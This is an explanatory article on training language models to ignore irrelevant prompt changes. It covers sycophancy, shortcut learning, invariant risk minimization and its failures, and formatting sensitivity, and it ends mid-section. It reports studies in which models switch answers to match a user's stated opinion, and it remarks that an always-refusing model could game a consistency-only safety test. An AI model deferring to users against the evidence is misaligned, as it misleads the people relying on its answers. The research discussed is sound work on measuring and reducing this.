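# Training Language Models to Ignore Irrelevant Prompt Changes: When It Makes Aligned Behavior Robust

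## What it means for an answer to ignore part of a prompt

Invariance training is a family of methods for making a language model respond the same way when part of its prompt, the text it continues or answers, changes in a way that should not matter. Models often respond to differences between prompts that have little to do with what the user wants to know. Researchers use invariance training to make a model's answers more consistent when questions are reworded, to reduce its undue agreement with users, and to keep it from complying with a harmful request just because the request is presented as part of a story.

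Three users ask a model for the capital of Australia, each giving the options (A) Canberra, (B) Sydney, (C) Melbourne and (D) Perth. The first writes "What is the capital of Australia?" The second writes "which city is the captial of australia", with a typo. The third copies the first user's question and adds "I think the answer is B." Canberra is correct in all three cases, but a model that gives that answer to the first user may give a different one to the other two.

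If the misspelled version changes the answer, the model has a fault called prompt sensitivity. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) measured it in *Brittlebench* by making small changes of this kind to standard test questions. Typing errors alone lowered the score of Claude Opus 4.5, a commercial model from 2025, by roughly 2% on MMLU, a widely used exam-style benchmark. In 63% of cases, a single kind of change altered the ranking of the models they tested.

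The third user has added a cue, which is text that points towards an answer, whether or not it carries any evidence. The question is the clean prompt without the added sentence and the cued prompt with it. A model that switches its answer to Sydney because the user favours Sydney is sycophantic, because it gives the user's view more weight than the evidence for that view warrants. This definition follows the account of factual sycophancy in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026). Other researchers use the word more widely. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 70 papers and surveyed 106 experts. About 94% of the experts called sycophancy a significant problem, but they disagreed about whether it includes behaviour such as softening criticism or using a reassuring tone. They broadly agreed that it includes deference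 to a user's stated position, which is the form that matters most here.

A model that can name the capital of Australia can still be swayed by either change, partly because training strengthens whatever helps predict the right output, including features linked to it only by accident in the data. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) describes a network trained to tell cows from camels using photographs in which most cows stand on grass and most camels on sand. The network can do well by sorting green landscapes from beige ones, but it then fails on a cow at the beach. The landscape is a spurious feature, meaning one that predicts the right answer in training for reasons that may not hold later.

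A learned rule that relies on such a feature is a shortcut. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to distinguish stars from moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left of the image, and the moons were always in the other two corners. The network learned the positions, so it did very well on new images with the same layout but no better than guessing once the shapes moved. The training images didn't show that shape was the intended feature, because a rule based on shape and a rule based on position fitted them equally well. Someone has to supply that information separately, and requiring invariance is one way to do so.

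Language models also pick up shortcuts from sentence structure. Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, report that a model which answers "France" to "Where is Paris located?" also answers "France" to the nonsense question "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" To study this effect in a controlled experiment, they trained models on data in which each subject area had its own sentence pattern. The largest model, with 13 billion parameters, completed 94% of facts correctly when the pattern matched the subject and 40% when it came from a different subject. Replacing key words with antonyms while keeping the matching pattern left the score at 93%. Scrambled sentences like the one about Paris scored only 13% in this experiment, so the antonym result is better evidence that sentence structure can override meaning.

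### How training changes a model

A language model first learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, across a huge body of text. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives a model trained only this way the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", and it supplies the name, then continues with unrelated fragments of web text. It takes later stages of training to make the model an assistant that gives usable replies.

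Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller set of chosen examples. In supervised fine-tuning, each example pairs a prompt with a response to imitate, and training adjusts the model's parameters to make that response more probable, token by token.

In preference optimization, people or another model compare whole responses to the same prompt, and training makes the preferred kind more likely and the rejected kind less likely. Many pipelines first train a reward model, a separate network that predicts these preferences as a score. Shapira and colleagues cite earlier findings that both human raters and preference models score a response higher when it affirms the user, so training can produce sycophancy by rewarding agreement.

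In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own responses, and a reward model or an automatic check of the answer scores them. The textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) notes that the basic update closely resembles supervised training. The difference is that each response is weighted by its reward, so training reinforces high-scoring responses more strongly.

Some methods act on a model's internal activations, the long lists of numbers that each layer computes for every token in a prompt. Researchers can read and overwrite these numbers. In an example from Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a model completes "Paris is the capital of" with "France". An experimenter copies in activations recorded on "Rome is the capital of" and checks whether the output changes to "Italy". If it does, those activations carried the information about the city. With the same access,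 a training method can push the activations on a cued prompt towards those on the clean one.

Pres and colleagues criticize the standard objectives for scoring each prompt separately. If a model answers "Sydney" after the user writes "I think the answer is B", that response looks like any other wrong answer when viewed alone. The user's influence becomes visible only when the response is compared with the answer to the clean prompt, so they propose scoring pairs of responses.

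### Invariance and sensitivity

Write *f* for the model and *g* for some change to a prompt *x*, such as adding the user's opinion. The model is invariant to the change if

*f*(*g*(*x*)) = *f*(*x*) for every prompt *x*.

A model can word the same answer in many ways, so researchers usually compare the option it chooses, the meaning of its response or the probabilities it assigns, rather than the exact text. Sensitivity is the complementary property that behavior changes when something relevant in the input changes. For example, replacing "Australia" with "Austria" should change the answer.

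Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, supply a stricter definition, which uses the language of causes. Drawn for the third user, the situation looks like this:

```
question ------------> correct answer
   |                         :
   |                         :   (associated, no causal arrow)
   v                         :
prompt <------------- user's opinion
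```

The question determines the correct answer. The question and the user's opinion together make up the prompt, which is all the model receives. No arrow runs from the opinion to the correct answer, because changing the user's opinion from Sydney to Perth would not change Australia's capital. The dotted line shows that the opinion and the correct answer may still be correlated, since facts about Australia determine the correct answer and also influence what users believe, through atlases and school lessons.

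Let *Z* be the opinion, and let *X*(*z*) be the prompt as it would have been had the opinion been *z*, with everything else the same. A model *f* is counterfactually invariant to *Z* if

*f*(*X*(*z*)) = *f*(*X*(*z′*)) for all opinions *z* and *z′*,

setting aside cases of probability zero. The condition applies to each individual prompt. That makes it stricter than the independence tests that follow from it, which concern averages over many inputs. It also differs from the aim of invariant risk minimization, which looks for features on which a single predictor is optimal in every set of training data.

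Nobody can check the definition directly on product reviews, the kind of data Veitch and colleagues studied, because nobody can observe the review that a disappointed customer would have written if pleased. Prompts are often easier to check, because anyone can delete "I think the answer is B", or change the letter, and run the model again. Most methods for training models to ignore a hint depend on being able to do this.

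If the association between users' opinions and the truth shifts from one group of users to another, a model that has learned to rely on those opinions will fail when its users change. Veitch and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions about the causal structure, the counterfactually invariant predictor that is most accurate on the training data remains the most accurate invariant predictor after such a shift. But if the association is strong and stable, an invariant model discards information it could have used.

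Invariance is also very easy to achieve. A model that answers "A" to everything satisfies both definitions for any change to the prompt and any choice of *Z*, but it scores only 25% on four-option questions with the correct letters evenly spread. Arjovsky and colleagues note that in statistical prediction, too, a predictor that uses no features is invariant and nearly useless. A model that refuses every request is a more worrying example, because it would get a perfect score on a safety test that only counted inconsistencies. Pres and colleagues therefore recommend combining any reward for consistency with either an ordinary training objective that rewards good answers or a penalty for drifting far from the original model.

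That rules out the constant answer, but a model can still be accurate on clean prompts, unaffected by cues, and reject help that would have corrected it. Shapira and colleagues compared how often models changed their answer to match a suggestion from the user with how often they did so for a source described as trustworthy, such as an expert or a textbook. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and the trustworthy source's 27% of the time, while Claude Sonnet 5 did so 78% and 98% of the time. Half the questions in this comparison were ones the model had first answered wrongly, paired with a suggestion of the right answer, so part of Opus 5's apparent firmness was a failure to accept correction.

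### When a hint is evidence

How far should a hint move a model? Suppose that on some harder question a model gives the four options probabilities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, and the user names the second, B. Suppose also that users like this one are right 70% of the time and that their errors fall evenly on the wrong options. If B is correct, the user names it with probability 0.7. If another option is correct, the remaining 0.3 spreads over three wrong options, and the user names B with probability 0.1. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, gives

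P(B | user names B) = (0.7 × 0.3) / (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7) = 0.21 / 0.28 = 0.75.

The last 0.7 in the denominator is the prior probability that B is wrong. The probability of option A falls from 0.5 to about 0.18, so the model should change its answer.

Now suppose the user is right 25% of the time, no better than someone picking letters at random. The user names B with probability 0.25 whether or not B is correct, so the probability of B stays at 0.3. A cue is evidentially irrelevant only when it is equally likely whichever answer is correct. An unreliable cue can still be evidence. A user who is right 10% of the time does worse than chance, so their naming B should lower its probability from 0.3 to 0.125.

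With these starting probabilities, B becomes more likely than A once the user is right more than about 36% of the time, so even a fairly unreliable user's hint can be worth following. If the model's probabilities are accurate, ignoring a user who is right 70% of the time leaves it with 50% accuracy on questions like this, while updating correctly gives it 70%. The hint should matter less when the model starts out more confident. If it had given A a probability of 0.97 and the other options 0.01 each, the same hint would raise B only to about 0.07. A well-informed model should therefore barely change its probabilities on a question like the capital of Australia, and training it to keep its answer does little harm.

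Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) turned this reasoning into a measurement in *BASIL*. They asked models for the probability of an outcome, the probability of a piece of evidence if the outcome were true and if it were false, and the probability of the outcome after seeing the evidence. They then compared the last figure with the one Bayes' rule gives from the others. To isolate the user's influence, they also varied whether the outcome was predicted by nobody, an unnamed third party, or the user. They define sycophancy as the extra shift that appears when a prediction comes from the user rather than from someone else.

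In ordinary conversation, nobody gives the model a figure like 70%, so Shapira and colleagues use Bayes' rule as a standard for judging an update and don't claim that models compute it. They also insist on judging the update by the information available when the model answered. The 70% user in the example will be wrong in a quarter of the cases where B reaches 0.75, but moving to B was still reasonable in those cases. In their experiments, two GPT-5.6 models and two Claude 5 models were told how often a source had been correct on earlier questions, and they followed it more often when the stated accuracy was higher. This suggests that current systems at least respond to reliability in the right direction.

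### Three senses of "irrelevant"

Part of a prompt can be irrelevant because it carries no evidence. Researchers also call a change irrelevant when it does not alter the task. Romanou and colleagues, for example, say a change preserves a question's meaning if the expected answer stays the same and no information needed to reach it is lost. A typing error meets both conditions, but adding "in 1920" to a question about where Australia's parliament sits changes the expected answer, because the parliament sat in Melbourne until 1927.

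"I think the answer is B" also passes this test, since it changes neither the question nor its correct answer. But as the calculation above showed, it may still be good evidence. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, describe a hint in nearly these words as giving no valid evidence. That is a fair description when an experimenter attaches the hint without regard to the truth, but not necessarily when it comes from a user who has just looked up the answer. The difference matters in practice because they found that training models to answer the same way with and without such hints reduced the influence of correct hints about as much as that of wrong ones.

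The third sense is moral. Geirhos and colleagues mention hiring algorithms that learned from résumés to favour men. An applicant's sex may well help predict whom a company hired in the past, which makes it evidence about the label, but the objection to using it is that it should have no bearing on who gets the job. Veitch and colleagues observe that when *Z* is a protected attribute such as sex or race, counterfactual invariance is the same condition as counterfactual fairness, an established definition in discrimination research. They take the choice of *Z* as given in their mathematics, and write that the analyst must judge whether a particular dependence is spurious in light of the intended use.

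Some differences between users should change a response. Pres and colleagues want models to respect the values of different groups, provided that users state those values rather than the model inferring them from protected attributes. Evidence cannot settle these differences in values. Atwell and colleagues include moral judgements among their test tasks, but they treat agreement with Bayes' rule as a standard of coherence and do not claim that a coherent answer is morally correct.

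A remark can also matter morally while being irrelevant in both of the other senses. Suppose someone asks for the maximum safe dose of a common painkiller and mentions that they intend to hurt themselves. The remark isn't evidence about the dose and doesn't change the pharmacological question. It should still change the response, and a model trained to reply as if it were absent would have lost the ability to act on it.

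## Invariant risk minimization: what it promised and where it fails

In the examples so far, a person decided which part of the input the model should ignore. That works for a typing error or a user's remark about Sydney. It is harder with a photograph, where a network may rely on the grass, the light or some pattern of pixels that nobody has thought to name. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) is a training method meant to find such spurious features by comparing sets of examples collected under different conditions. It did well on the test problem its inventors built for it, but it often fails elsewhere, and researchers have since worked out why.

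### Causes keep predicting

IRM grew out of invariant causal prediction, a statistical method for finding causes. The method assumes that a prediction based on the direct causes of an outcome keeps working when other things change. For example, low air pressure still predicts a storm after someone has tampered with the barometer, but the barometer's reading no longer does.

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, turned this property into a test. Their data come in separate blocks called environments, such as different experiments. Let *Y* be the outcome and *X* the measured variables. In the linear version, they assume that in every environment *e*

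*Yᵉ* = μ + *Xᵉ*γ + *εᵉ*,

where only the causes of *Y* have non-zero coefficients in γ. The noise *εᵉ* is independent of those causes and has the same distribution everywhere. Anything else about *X* may change between environments, but nothing may interfere with *Y* directly.

An analyst predicts *Y* from each possible set of variables, tests whether the same coefficients and spread of errors fit every environment, and discards the sets that fail. The set of true causes should pass, so a variable that appears in every remaining set is very probably a cause. The analyst can choose in advance how much risk of a false claim to accept. In gene-knockout data, for example, one gene's activity varied more in the knockout experiments than in the others. The difference was no longer significant once Peters and colleagues accounted for a second gene's activity, so the second gene remained a candidate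 cause.

The environments have to differ for this to work. If they are all alike and the variables follow a joint normal distribution, every set of variables passes and the method identifies no causes. The test also compares groups rather than individuals, because each unit appears in only one environment. For example, no sample is observed both with the gene intact and with it knocked out.

Thirty variables already give more than a billion sets to test. Arjovsky and colleagues add that pixels are awkward to treat as causes. People label a picture "cow" because of the animal in it, which no single pixel represents.

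### The IRM objective

IRM therefore learns its own features. It splits the model into a representation Φ, which turns an input into features, and a classifier *w*, which turns those features into a prediction. Its central requirement is that the same classifier be the best possible in every training environment.

Arjovsky and colleagues illustrate this with an outcome *Y*, its cause *X*₁ and its effect *X*₂. *Y* equals *X*₁ plus noise with variance σ², and *X*₂ equals *Y* plus noise with variance 1. The best linear prediction of *Y* from both variables gives *X*₁ a weight of 1/(σ² + 1) and *X*₂ a weight of σ²/(σ² + 1). The weight on *X*₂ is therefore 0.91 in an environment where σ² is 10 and 0.95 in one where it is 20. The best prediction from *X*₁ alone gives it a weight of 1 in both. Ordinary training on the pooled data relies mostly on *X*₂, which is the more accurate predictor until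 something disturbs it. If someone fixes *X*₂ at a million, the prediction is off by more than 900,000.

Written out, the IRM problem is

minimize Σₑ *Rᵉ*(*w* ∘ Φ) over Φ and *w*,
such that *w* is the best classifier on top of Φ in every training environment *e*.

*Rᵉ* is the average loss in environment *e*, and *w* ∘ Φ means applying Φ first and then *w*. The sum rewards accurate predictions, which rules out a constant answer. Under the constraint, refitting the classifier to any one environment would not lower its loss there.

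Checking the constraint exactly would require solving a separate optimization problem for each environment at every step of training. The practical version, IRMv1, replaces it with a penalty:

minimize Σₑ [ *Rᵉ*(Φ) + λ · (d*Rᵉ*(*w* · Φ)/d*w* at *w* = 1)² ] over Φ.

Φ now produces the prediction itself, and *w* is a dummy number fixed at 1. The derivative shows whether multiplying all the model's outputs in environment *e* by slightly more or less than 1 would lower the loss there. If it would, the model is overconfident or underconfident in that environment. λ sets the weight of this penalty relative to accuracy, and λ = 0 is ordinary training.

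### Coloured digits

To test the method on images, Arjovsky and colleagues modified MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. They gave digits 0 to 4 one label and digits 5 to 9 the other, then flipped a random 25% of the labels, so that a classifier that identified every digit correctly would predict the label 75% of the time. They also coloured each image red or green to match its label, with a different error rate in each environment. Rules that use only the digit's shape or only its colour would score as follows.

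| Rule | First training environment | Second training environment | Test environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Colour | 80% | 90% | 10% |

If the two training environments are the same size, the colour rule averages 85% accuracy across them. When colour and shape disagree, colour is right more often, so ordinary training favours using colour.

A short calculation shows how the IRMv1 penalty separates colour from shape. Suppose the labels and colours are coded as +1 and −1, and the model outputs *c* times the colour. With half the squared error as the loss, the derivative in the penalty is *c*² − *cr*, where *r* is the share of images on which colour and label agree minus the share on which they disagree. For colour, *r* is 0.6 in the first environment and 0.8 in the second. No non-zero *c* makes both derivatives zero, so a model that relies on colour is always penalized.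 For shape, *r* is 0.5 in both environments, so a model that outputs 0.5 times the shape signal has no penalty.

The trained networks behaved broadly as this predicts.

| Training | Accuracy, training environments | Accuracy, test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |

IRM's accuracy came within about six points of that of a network given no colour information, even though no one had specified that colour was the problem. However, Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) point out in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* that the original experiment chose λ and other settings for IRM partly by accuracy in the test environment, which a developer would not know in a real application.

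### More spurious features than environments

For linear models, Arjovsky and colleagues proved that a predictor that is invariant across enough sufficiently varied training environments is invariant across all environments. In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) showed that, in a simple model of classification, there must be more training environments than spurious features. Otherwise, some predictor that uses spurious features satisfies the IRM constraint and has a lower training loss than the best predictor that avoids them.

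This happens because spurious features can be combined so that their variations cancel. Suppose that colour intensity and stroke thickness both correlate with the label, and that each has random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The table gives their average values for one class, and the averages for the other class are the negatives of these.

| Environment | Colour intensity | Stroke thickness | Sum |
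|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

With only the first two environments, colour and thickness each vary in how informative they are, but their sum is equally informative in both. The same classifier on the sum is therefore optimal in both, and it is right 98% of the time. If the digit's shape has an average value of 1 and the same noise, a rule based on shape is right only 84% of the time. Both rules satisfy the constraint, and the spurious rule, based on the sum, has the lower loss. If colour and thickness both later reverse, the spurious rule will be right 2% of the time. Once the third environment is added, that rule no longer satisfies the constraint, because no weighted combination of colour and thickness is equally informative in all three.

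The coloured digits had one spurious feature and two environments, which are just enough for one such feature. Rosenfeld and colleagues expect complex data such as images to have far more spurious features than there are environments available.

### Invariant only near the training data

With linear models, using more environments solves the problem. But for nonlinear models such as neural networks, Rosenfeld and colleagues proved by construction that a predictor can pass the test and still be unreliable.

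"The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization" treats the spurious features as coordinates in a high-dimensional space, where the examples from each training environment form a cloud. It draws a ball around each cloud, large enough to hold nearly all of its points. Inside the balls, the paper's predictor uses only the invariant features. Outside them, it uses all the features, exactly as ordinary training would. Almost no training examples fall outside the balls, so the penalty is close to zero. For 1,000 spurious features and balls with a radius about 22% larger than a typical example's distance from the centre, the paper's bound puts fewer than one training example in ten trillion outside.

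When a test environment's centre is far enough from all the training centres, nearly all its examples fall outside the balls, where the predictor matches one produced by ordinary training. If the relation between the spurious features and the label has also reversed strongly enough, the error rate can exceed 97%. No realistic amount of training data would be enough to distinguish this predictor from a truly invariant one.

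The theorem shows that such a predictor exists and that the objective cannot exclude it, but not that training a network would produce it. Kamath and colleagues also note that the construction depends on environments that barely overlap, so the predictor can memorize each one separately. Still, a milder version of the problem is familiar. *Against All Likelihood* (Lopez-Paz, 2026) gives the example of a network that adds three-digit binary numbers perfectly but may fail on four-digit ones, because its training did not constrain its output for them.

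Rosenfeld and colleagues argue that if the training environments covered the full range of conditions, ordinary training would do about as well as IRM. In the coloured-digit example, suppose colour agreed with the label 90%, 80%, 20% and 10% of the time in four equally large environments. The average agreement would be 50%, so a network trained on the pooled data would gain nothing by using colour. IRM is meant to help when the environments are too similar for the correlation to cancel out in this way, but the more similar they are, the less evidence they provide about which features are spurious. The theory text *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the limiting case, in which a spurious feature also looks invariant because the environments do not vary the right factor.

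Training on many environments does not guarantee coverage either. Kamath and colleagues constructed a family of environments, indexed by a number between 0 and 1, in which even training on every environment below 0.25 fails to identify the predictors that are invariant across the whole family, because the relation between features and label changes at higher values. They could rule this out only by assuming that the environments vary in a particularly smooth way.

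### What the practical penalty misses

The failures above come from having the wrong environments. Kamath and colleagues found another failure, in a problem with only two bits of input, that comes from replacing the exact IRM constraint with the IRMv1 penalty.

The first bit plays the part of the digit's shape and agrees with the label 90% of the time. The second plays the part of colour and disagrees with the label with probability β, which is 0.2 in one training environment and 0.25 in the other. Let *a* be the model's output when both bits point to +1, and *b* its output when shape points to +1 and colour to −1. For the opposite inputs, the outputs are −*a* and −*b*. A model that ignores colour has *a* = *b*. Setting the derivative in the penalty to zero gives

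*a*²(0.9 − 0.8β) + *b*²(0.1 + 0.8β) = *a*(0.9 − β) + *b*(β − 0.1).

Both sides change linearly with β, so if they are equal in two environments, they are equal in all of them. That requires either *a* = *b* or *a* + *b* = 1.25. The first case gives the intended solution, where both outputs are 0.8, and a useless one, where both are 0. The second case allows *a* = 0.956 and *b* = 0.294. A model with these outputs relies on colour, yet its penalty is zero in every environment of this kind.

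It also has a lower training loss than the intended solution, so it minimizes the IRMv1 objective when λ is very large. The next table gives the losses when the test environment reverses the colours (β = 0.9).

| Predictor | First training environment | Second training environment | Test environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Exact IRM | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRMv1 with very large λ | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
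| Always output 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The penalty fails here because it multiplies all outputs by the same number. In the training environments, the model is overconfident when the two bits agree and underconfident when they disagree, and the two errors cancel. The exact constraint allows the classifier to adjust each output separately, which would reveal both errors. Adding more training environments like the first two does not help, because the unwanted predictor passes in those too.

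The first three predictors in the table make the same yes-or-no decisions, so the damage is to their confidence rather than their accuracy. When Kamath and colleagues trained real networks on coloured digits with these proportions, IRMv1 did about as badly as ordinary training. With the original proportions, its test loss was clearly lower than that of ordinary training.

Sampling noise adds a further difficulty. If shape disagrees with the label exactly 25% of the time in three environments, the rates in finite samples might be 24.5%, 25.5% and 25.1%. Kamath and colleagues found that with these small differences, the only predictor that satisfied the constraint exactly was the one that always outputs 0. A very large λ therefore pushes the model towards that useless predictor, while a small λ lets it use the shortcut again. The right value depends on the amount of data, and they knew of no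 principled way to choose it.

Even the exact method can choose badly when there are several invariant predictors. In another of their examples, two predictors have a stable relation to the label. One has a loss of 0.47 in every environment, while the other's loss ranges from about 0.455 to 0.5 across environments. If the training data come only from environments where the second has the lower loss, IRM selects it, although its worst-case loss is higher.

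### Features that reveal the environment

The exact constraint requires examples with the same feature value to have the same average label in every environment where that value occurs. If no value occurs in more than one environment, the features satisfy the constraint automatically. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2021) showed how a network can exploit this in *Out-of-distribution Prediction with Invariant Risk Minimization*.

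In their version of the coloured digits, 90% of the images in the first training environment belong to class 1, compared with 10% in the second. Class 1 is green in the first environment and blue in the second, while class 0 is red in both. A network that could tell the environments apart might give class 1 a probability of 0.9 for every image in the first and 0.1 for every image in the second. It would be right 90% of the time, compared with 75% for a shape rule. Its predicted probability would also match the proportion of class 1 images in each environment, so the IRMv1 penalty would be zero.

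The network sees only the image, so how well this works depends on how reliably the colours follow the scheme. When they followed it 80% of the time, IRM scored 58.0% in a test environment with different colour associations, and ordinary training scored 30.2%. At 90%, the scores were 49.3% and 24.6%. A network trained on grey images scored about 73% in both cases. IRM still did better than ordinary training, but it lost much of what it had achieved on the original digits, and balancing the classes within each environment did not restore it.

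Guo and colleagues then added a second penalty, which pushes the features of each class to have the same distribution in every environment. Features that reveal the environment violate this condition. The better of their two versions raised the test score from 58.0% to 70.2% when colours followed the scheme 80% of the time, but made no difference when they followed it 90% of the time.

### The comparison with ordinary training

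All these examples are artificial. To test IRM on more realistic problems, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, who had both helped invent it, built DomainBed, which they introduced in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020). DomainBed is a shared benchmark for methods that are trained on several environments and tested on a new one. They trained 45,900 networks to compare nine methods on seven image datasets, including photographs, cartoons and sketches of the same objects.

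Models trained the ordinary way averaged 67.0% accuracy in environments they had not seen, and models trained with IRM averaged 66.0%. No method beat ordinary training by more than one point on average. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspect their version of ordinary training did so well because they used a larger network, careful tuning and strong data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images).

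The results on coloured digits depended heavily on how the experimenters chose settings such as λ. These scores are averages over runs that hold out each of the three environments in turn, so they are not comparable with those from the original experiment.

| How the settings were chosen | Ordinary training | IRM |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on held-out data from the training environments | 52.0% | 51.8% |
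| Accuracy on a training environment left out in turn | 34.2% | 36.3% |
| Accuracy on data from the test environment | 58.5% | 70.2% |

IRM had a large advantage only when the experimenters could use the test environment to choose its settings. Choosing them by accuracy in the training environments favours models that use colour, because colour predicts the label there. Someone who knows that colour will mislead can choose a λ that suppresses it, but could also remove the colours. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that a method without a rule for choosing its settings is incomplete.

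DomainBed is stronger evidence against IRM as a general-purpose tool than against the idea of invariance. In most of its datasets, the images look different across environments, but the right label for a given image probably stays the same. Arjovsky and colleagues had themselves suggested that ordinary training has a good chance of succeeding when people label images consistently. IRM targets cases where a feature's relation to the label changes, and of the seven datasets, only the coloured digits were built to have that property.

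### Attempted repairs

One alternative is to minimize the loss in the worst training environment. Arjovsky and colleagues showed that this amounts to ordinary training with different weights on the environments, so it doesn't discover invariance. Another alternative, V-REx, penalizes differences in loss between environments. It can work on the coloured digits because the colour rule is wrong 20% of the time in one training environment and 10% in the other, while the shape rule is wrong 25% of the time in both. Cheng et al. (2026), in *Invariant Gradient Alignment for Robust Reasoning Distillation*, describe V-REx as more stable in practice than IRM, but Rosenfeld and colleagues extended their negative theorems to V-REx and several other variants. Cheng et al. also note that researchers designed this family of methods mainly to classify images and tables, not to generate text.

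*Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2021) obtains a guarantee for nonlinear models by assuming more about where the data come from. It assumes that a set of hidden variables generates each input in the same way in every environment, that no unmeasured factor influences both these variables and the label, and that the hidden variables follow a broad family of distributions given the label and the environment. Under these and some further conditions, the method recovers the hidden variables up to simple transformations, identifies which of them cause the label, and trains a classifier on those alone. The guarantee depends on these assumptions, which would be hard to verify for photographs and even harder for conversations.

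More recently, Wang, He and Cui (2026), in *From Objectives to What Models Learn*, asked when a penalty removes a shortcut without also removing the features worth keeping. They borrowed mathematics that physicists use to describe how a magnet loses its magnetism as it warms up. In their simplest model, a feature's weight falls to exactly zero once the strength of the penalty reaches

λ* = (*a*²/μ − μ)/γ,

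where *a* is how strongly the feature predicts the label, γ is how much its behavior varies between environments, and μ is the strength of weight decay, a standard pressure towards small weights. A useful range of penalties exists only if the shortcut's threshold is lower than the stable feature's.

Suppose μ is 0.1, colour has *a* = 0.7 and γ = 1, and shape has *a* = 0.5 and γ = 0.1. Colour disappears at a penalty of 4.8 and shape at 24, so any penalty in between removes colour and keeps shape. If shape appeared to vary as much as colour, its threshold would fall to 2.4, and an increasing penalty would remove shape first. Other penalties in the same analysis shrink a shortcut but don't eliminate it at any finite strength.

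Wang and colleagues confirmed these predictions in small networks, including some trained on a task built from MNIST, but their controlled tests used penalties based on known values of γ. They state that a finite number of training environments does not determine how sensitive the features are to the environment without added assumptions about structure or causes. The theory therefore explains what a penalty will do when the unstable features are already known, but not how to identify those features.

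### From environments to edited prompts

Lopez-Paz still defends invariance as a guide to truth, and now applies the idea to language models. Training a model to predict text rewards it for repeating whatever is common in that text, and common statements can be false. He proposes judging a statement by whether it holds up across relevant changes of circumstance. The difficulty is deciding which changes are relevant. He quotes the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, who holds that isolating a problem's essential features is equivalent to defining the changes that leave it essentially the same. IRM tries to infer those changes from differences between environments, whereas a developer who edits prompts has to specify them directly.

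Arjovsky and colleagues draw the same contrast at the end of their paper, between discovering unknown invariances and enforcing known ones through network design or altered training examples. Removing "I think the answer is B" from a prompt enforces a known invariance, and it gives the developer two prompts that differ only in that cue. IRM has no such pairs because each of its examples comes from a single environment.

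Pairs remove several of the problems described above. In the two-bit example, flipping the colour turns an input with output *a* into one with output *b*, so a developer could penalize (*a* − *b*)². That excludes the unwanted solution, whose outputs differ by 0.66, and leaves the intended one as the most accurate choice. Small sampling errors no longer matter much, since each pair holds everything else fixed. One environment is enough, and comparing the two outputs doesn't require correct labels.

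The two approaches can also remove different features. If users' hints are right 70% of the time in every environment, IRM treats them as a stable feature and lets the model use them. If hints are right 60% of the time in one environment and 90% in another, the exact constraint rules out relying on them, even though they carry information in both. Training on pairs with and without the hint suppresses its influence in either case, because the developer has already decided that it should not count, and the paired data can't show whether that decision is wrong.

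Coverage also remains a problem. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz describe data augmentation as removing features, and say it helps if the practitioner is lucky enough to choose alterations that cancel the harmful correlations. Recolouring every digit does not remove a correlation between stroke thickness and the label. Likewise, a developer who always deletes the same sentence from the end of a prompt has varied only one cue in one position. The model may learn to disregard users' unsupported opinions in general, or only sentences that begin "I think the answer is" and come last. Both rules fit the training pairs equally well, and a model that learned the narrower one may still follow a hint placed before the question.

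## Changes of wording and format that leave the question the same

A developer who trains a model on edited prompts has to choose edits that shouldn't change the answer. Formatting changes are the easiest choice, because a model clearly shouldn't answer differently when a line reads "ANSWER:" instead of "Answer:". A faithful paraphrase shouldn't change the answer either.

### How much formatting matters

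Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, wrote rules for generating formats that a person might choose, without changing the prompt's words. If a prompt labels its parts "Passage:" and "Answer:", an equivalent format might put the labels in capitals or replace the colons with dashes. For each of 53 tasks, the researchers sampled ten formats and measured the spread, the accuracy in the best format minus the accuracy in the worst.

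The median spread was 7.5 percentage points, and the largest was 76 points, for LLaMA-2-13B, an open model from 2023. Larger models, instruction tuning and extra worked examples in the prompt did not remove the effect. Formats that suited one model often didn't suit another, so the choice of format could determine which of two models scored higher. In comparisons of the LLaMA-2 models with 13 and 70 billion parameters, when one led by at least two points in one format, the other led by at least two points in a different format about 14% of the time.

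Two years later, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals*, varied only the character that separates the worked examples in a prompt. Across 30 symbols, the best and worst MMLU scores of three small open models differed by 18 to 29 points. GPT-4o averaged 69.3%, but scored 78.6% with "@" and an unusually low 33.0% with "?". Naming the separator in the prompt raised the score of one of the open models, Qwen2.5-7B, by about 14 points.

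### How much of it comes from the scoring

Many benchmarks use a program to score answers. The program either searches the response for a fixed pattern or compares the probabilities the model assigns to the listed options. If the pattern requires the option letter "A" and the model writes "The capital is Canberra", the program may mark a correct answer wrong.

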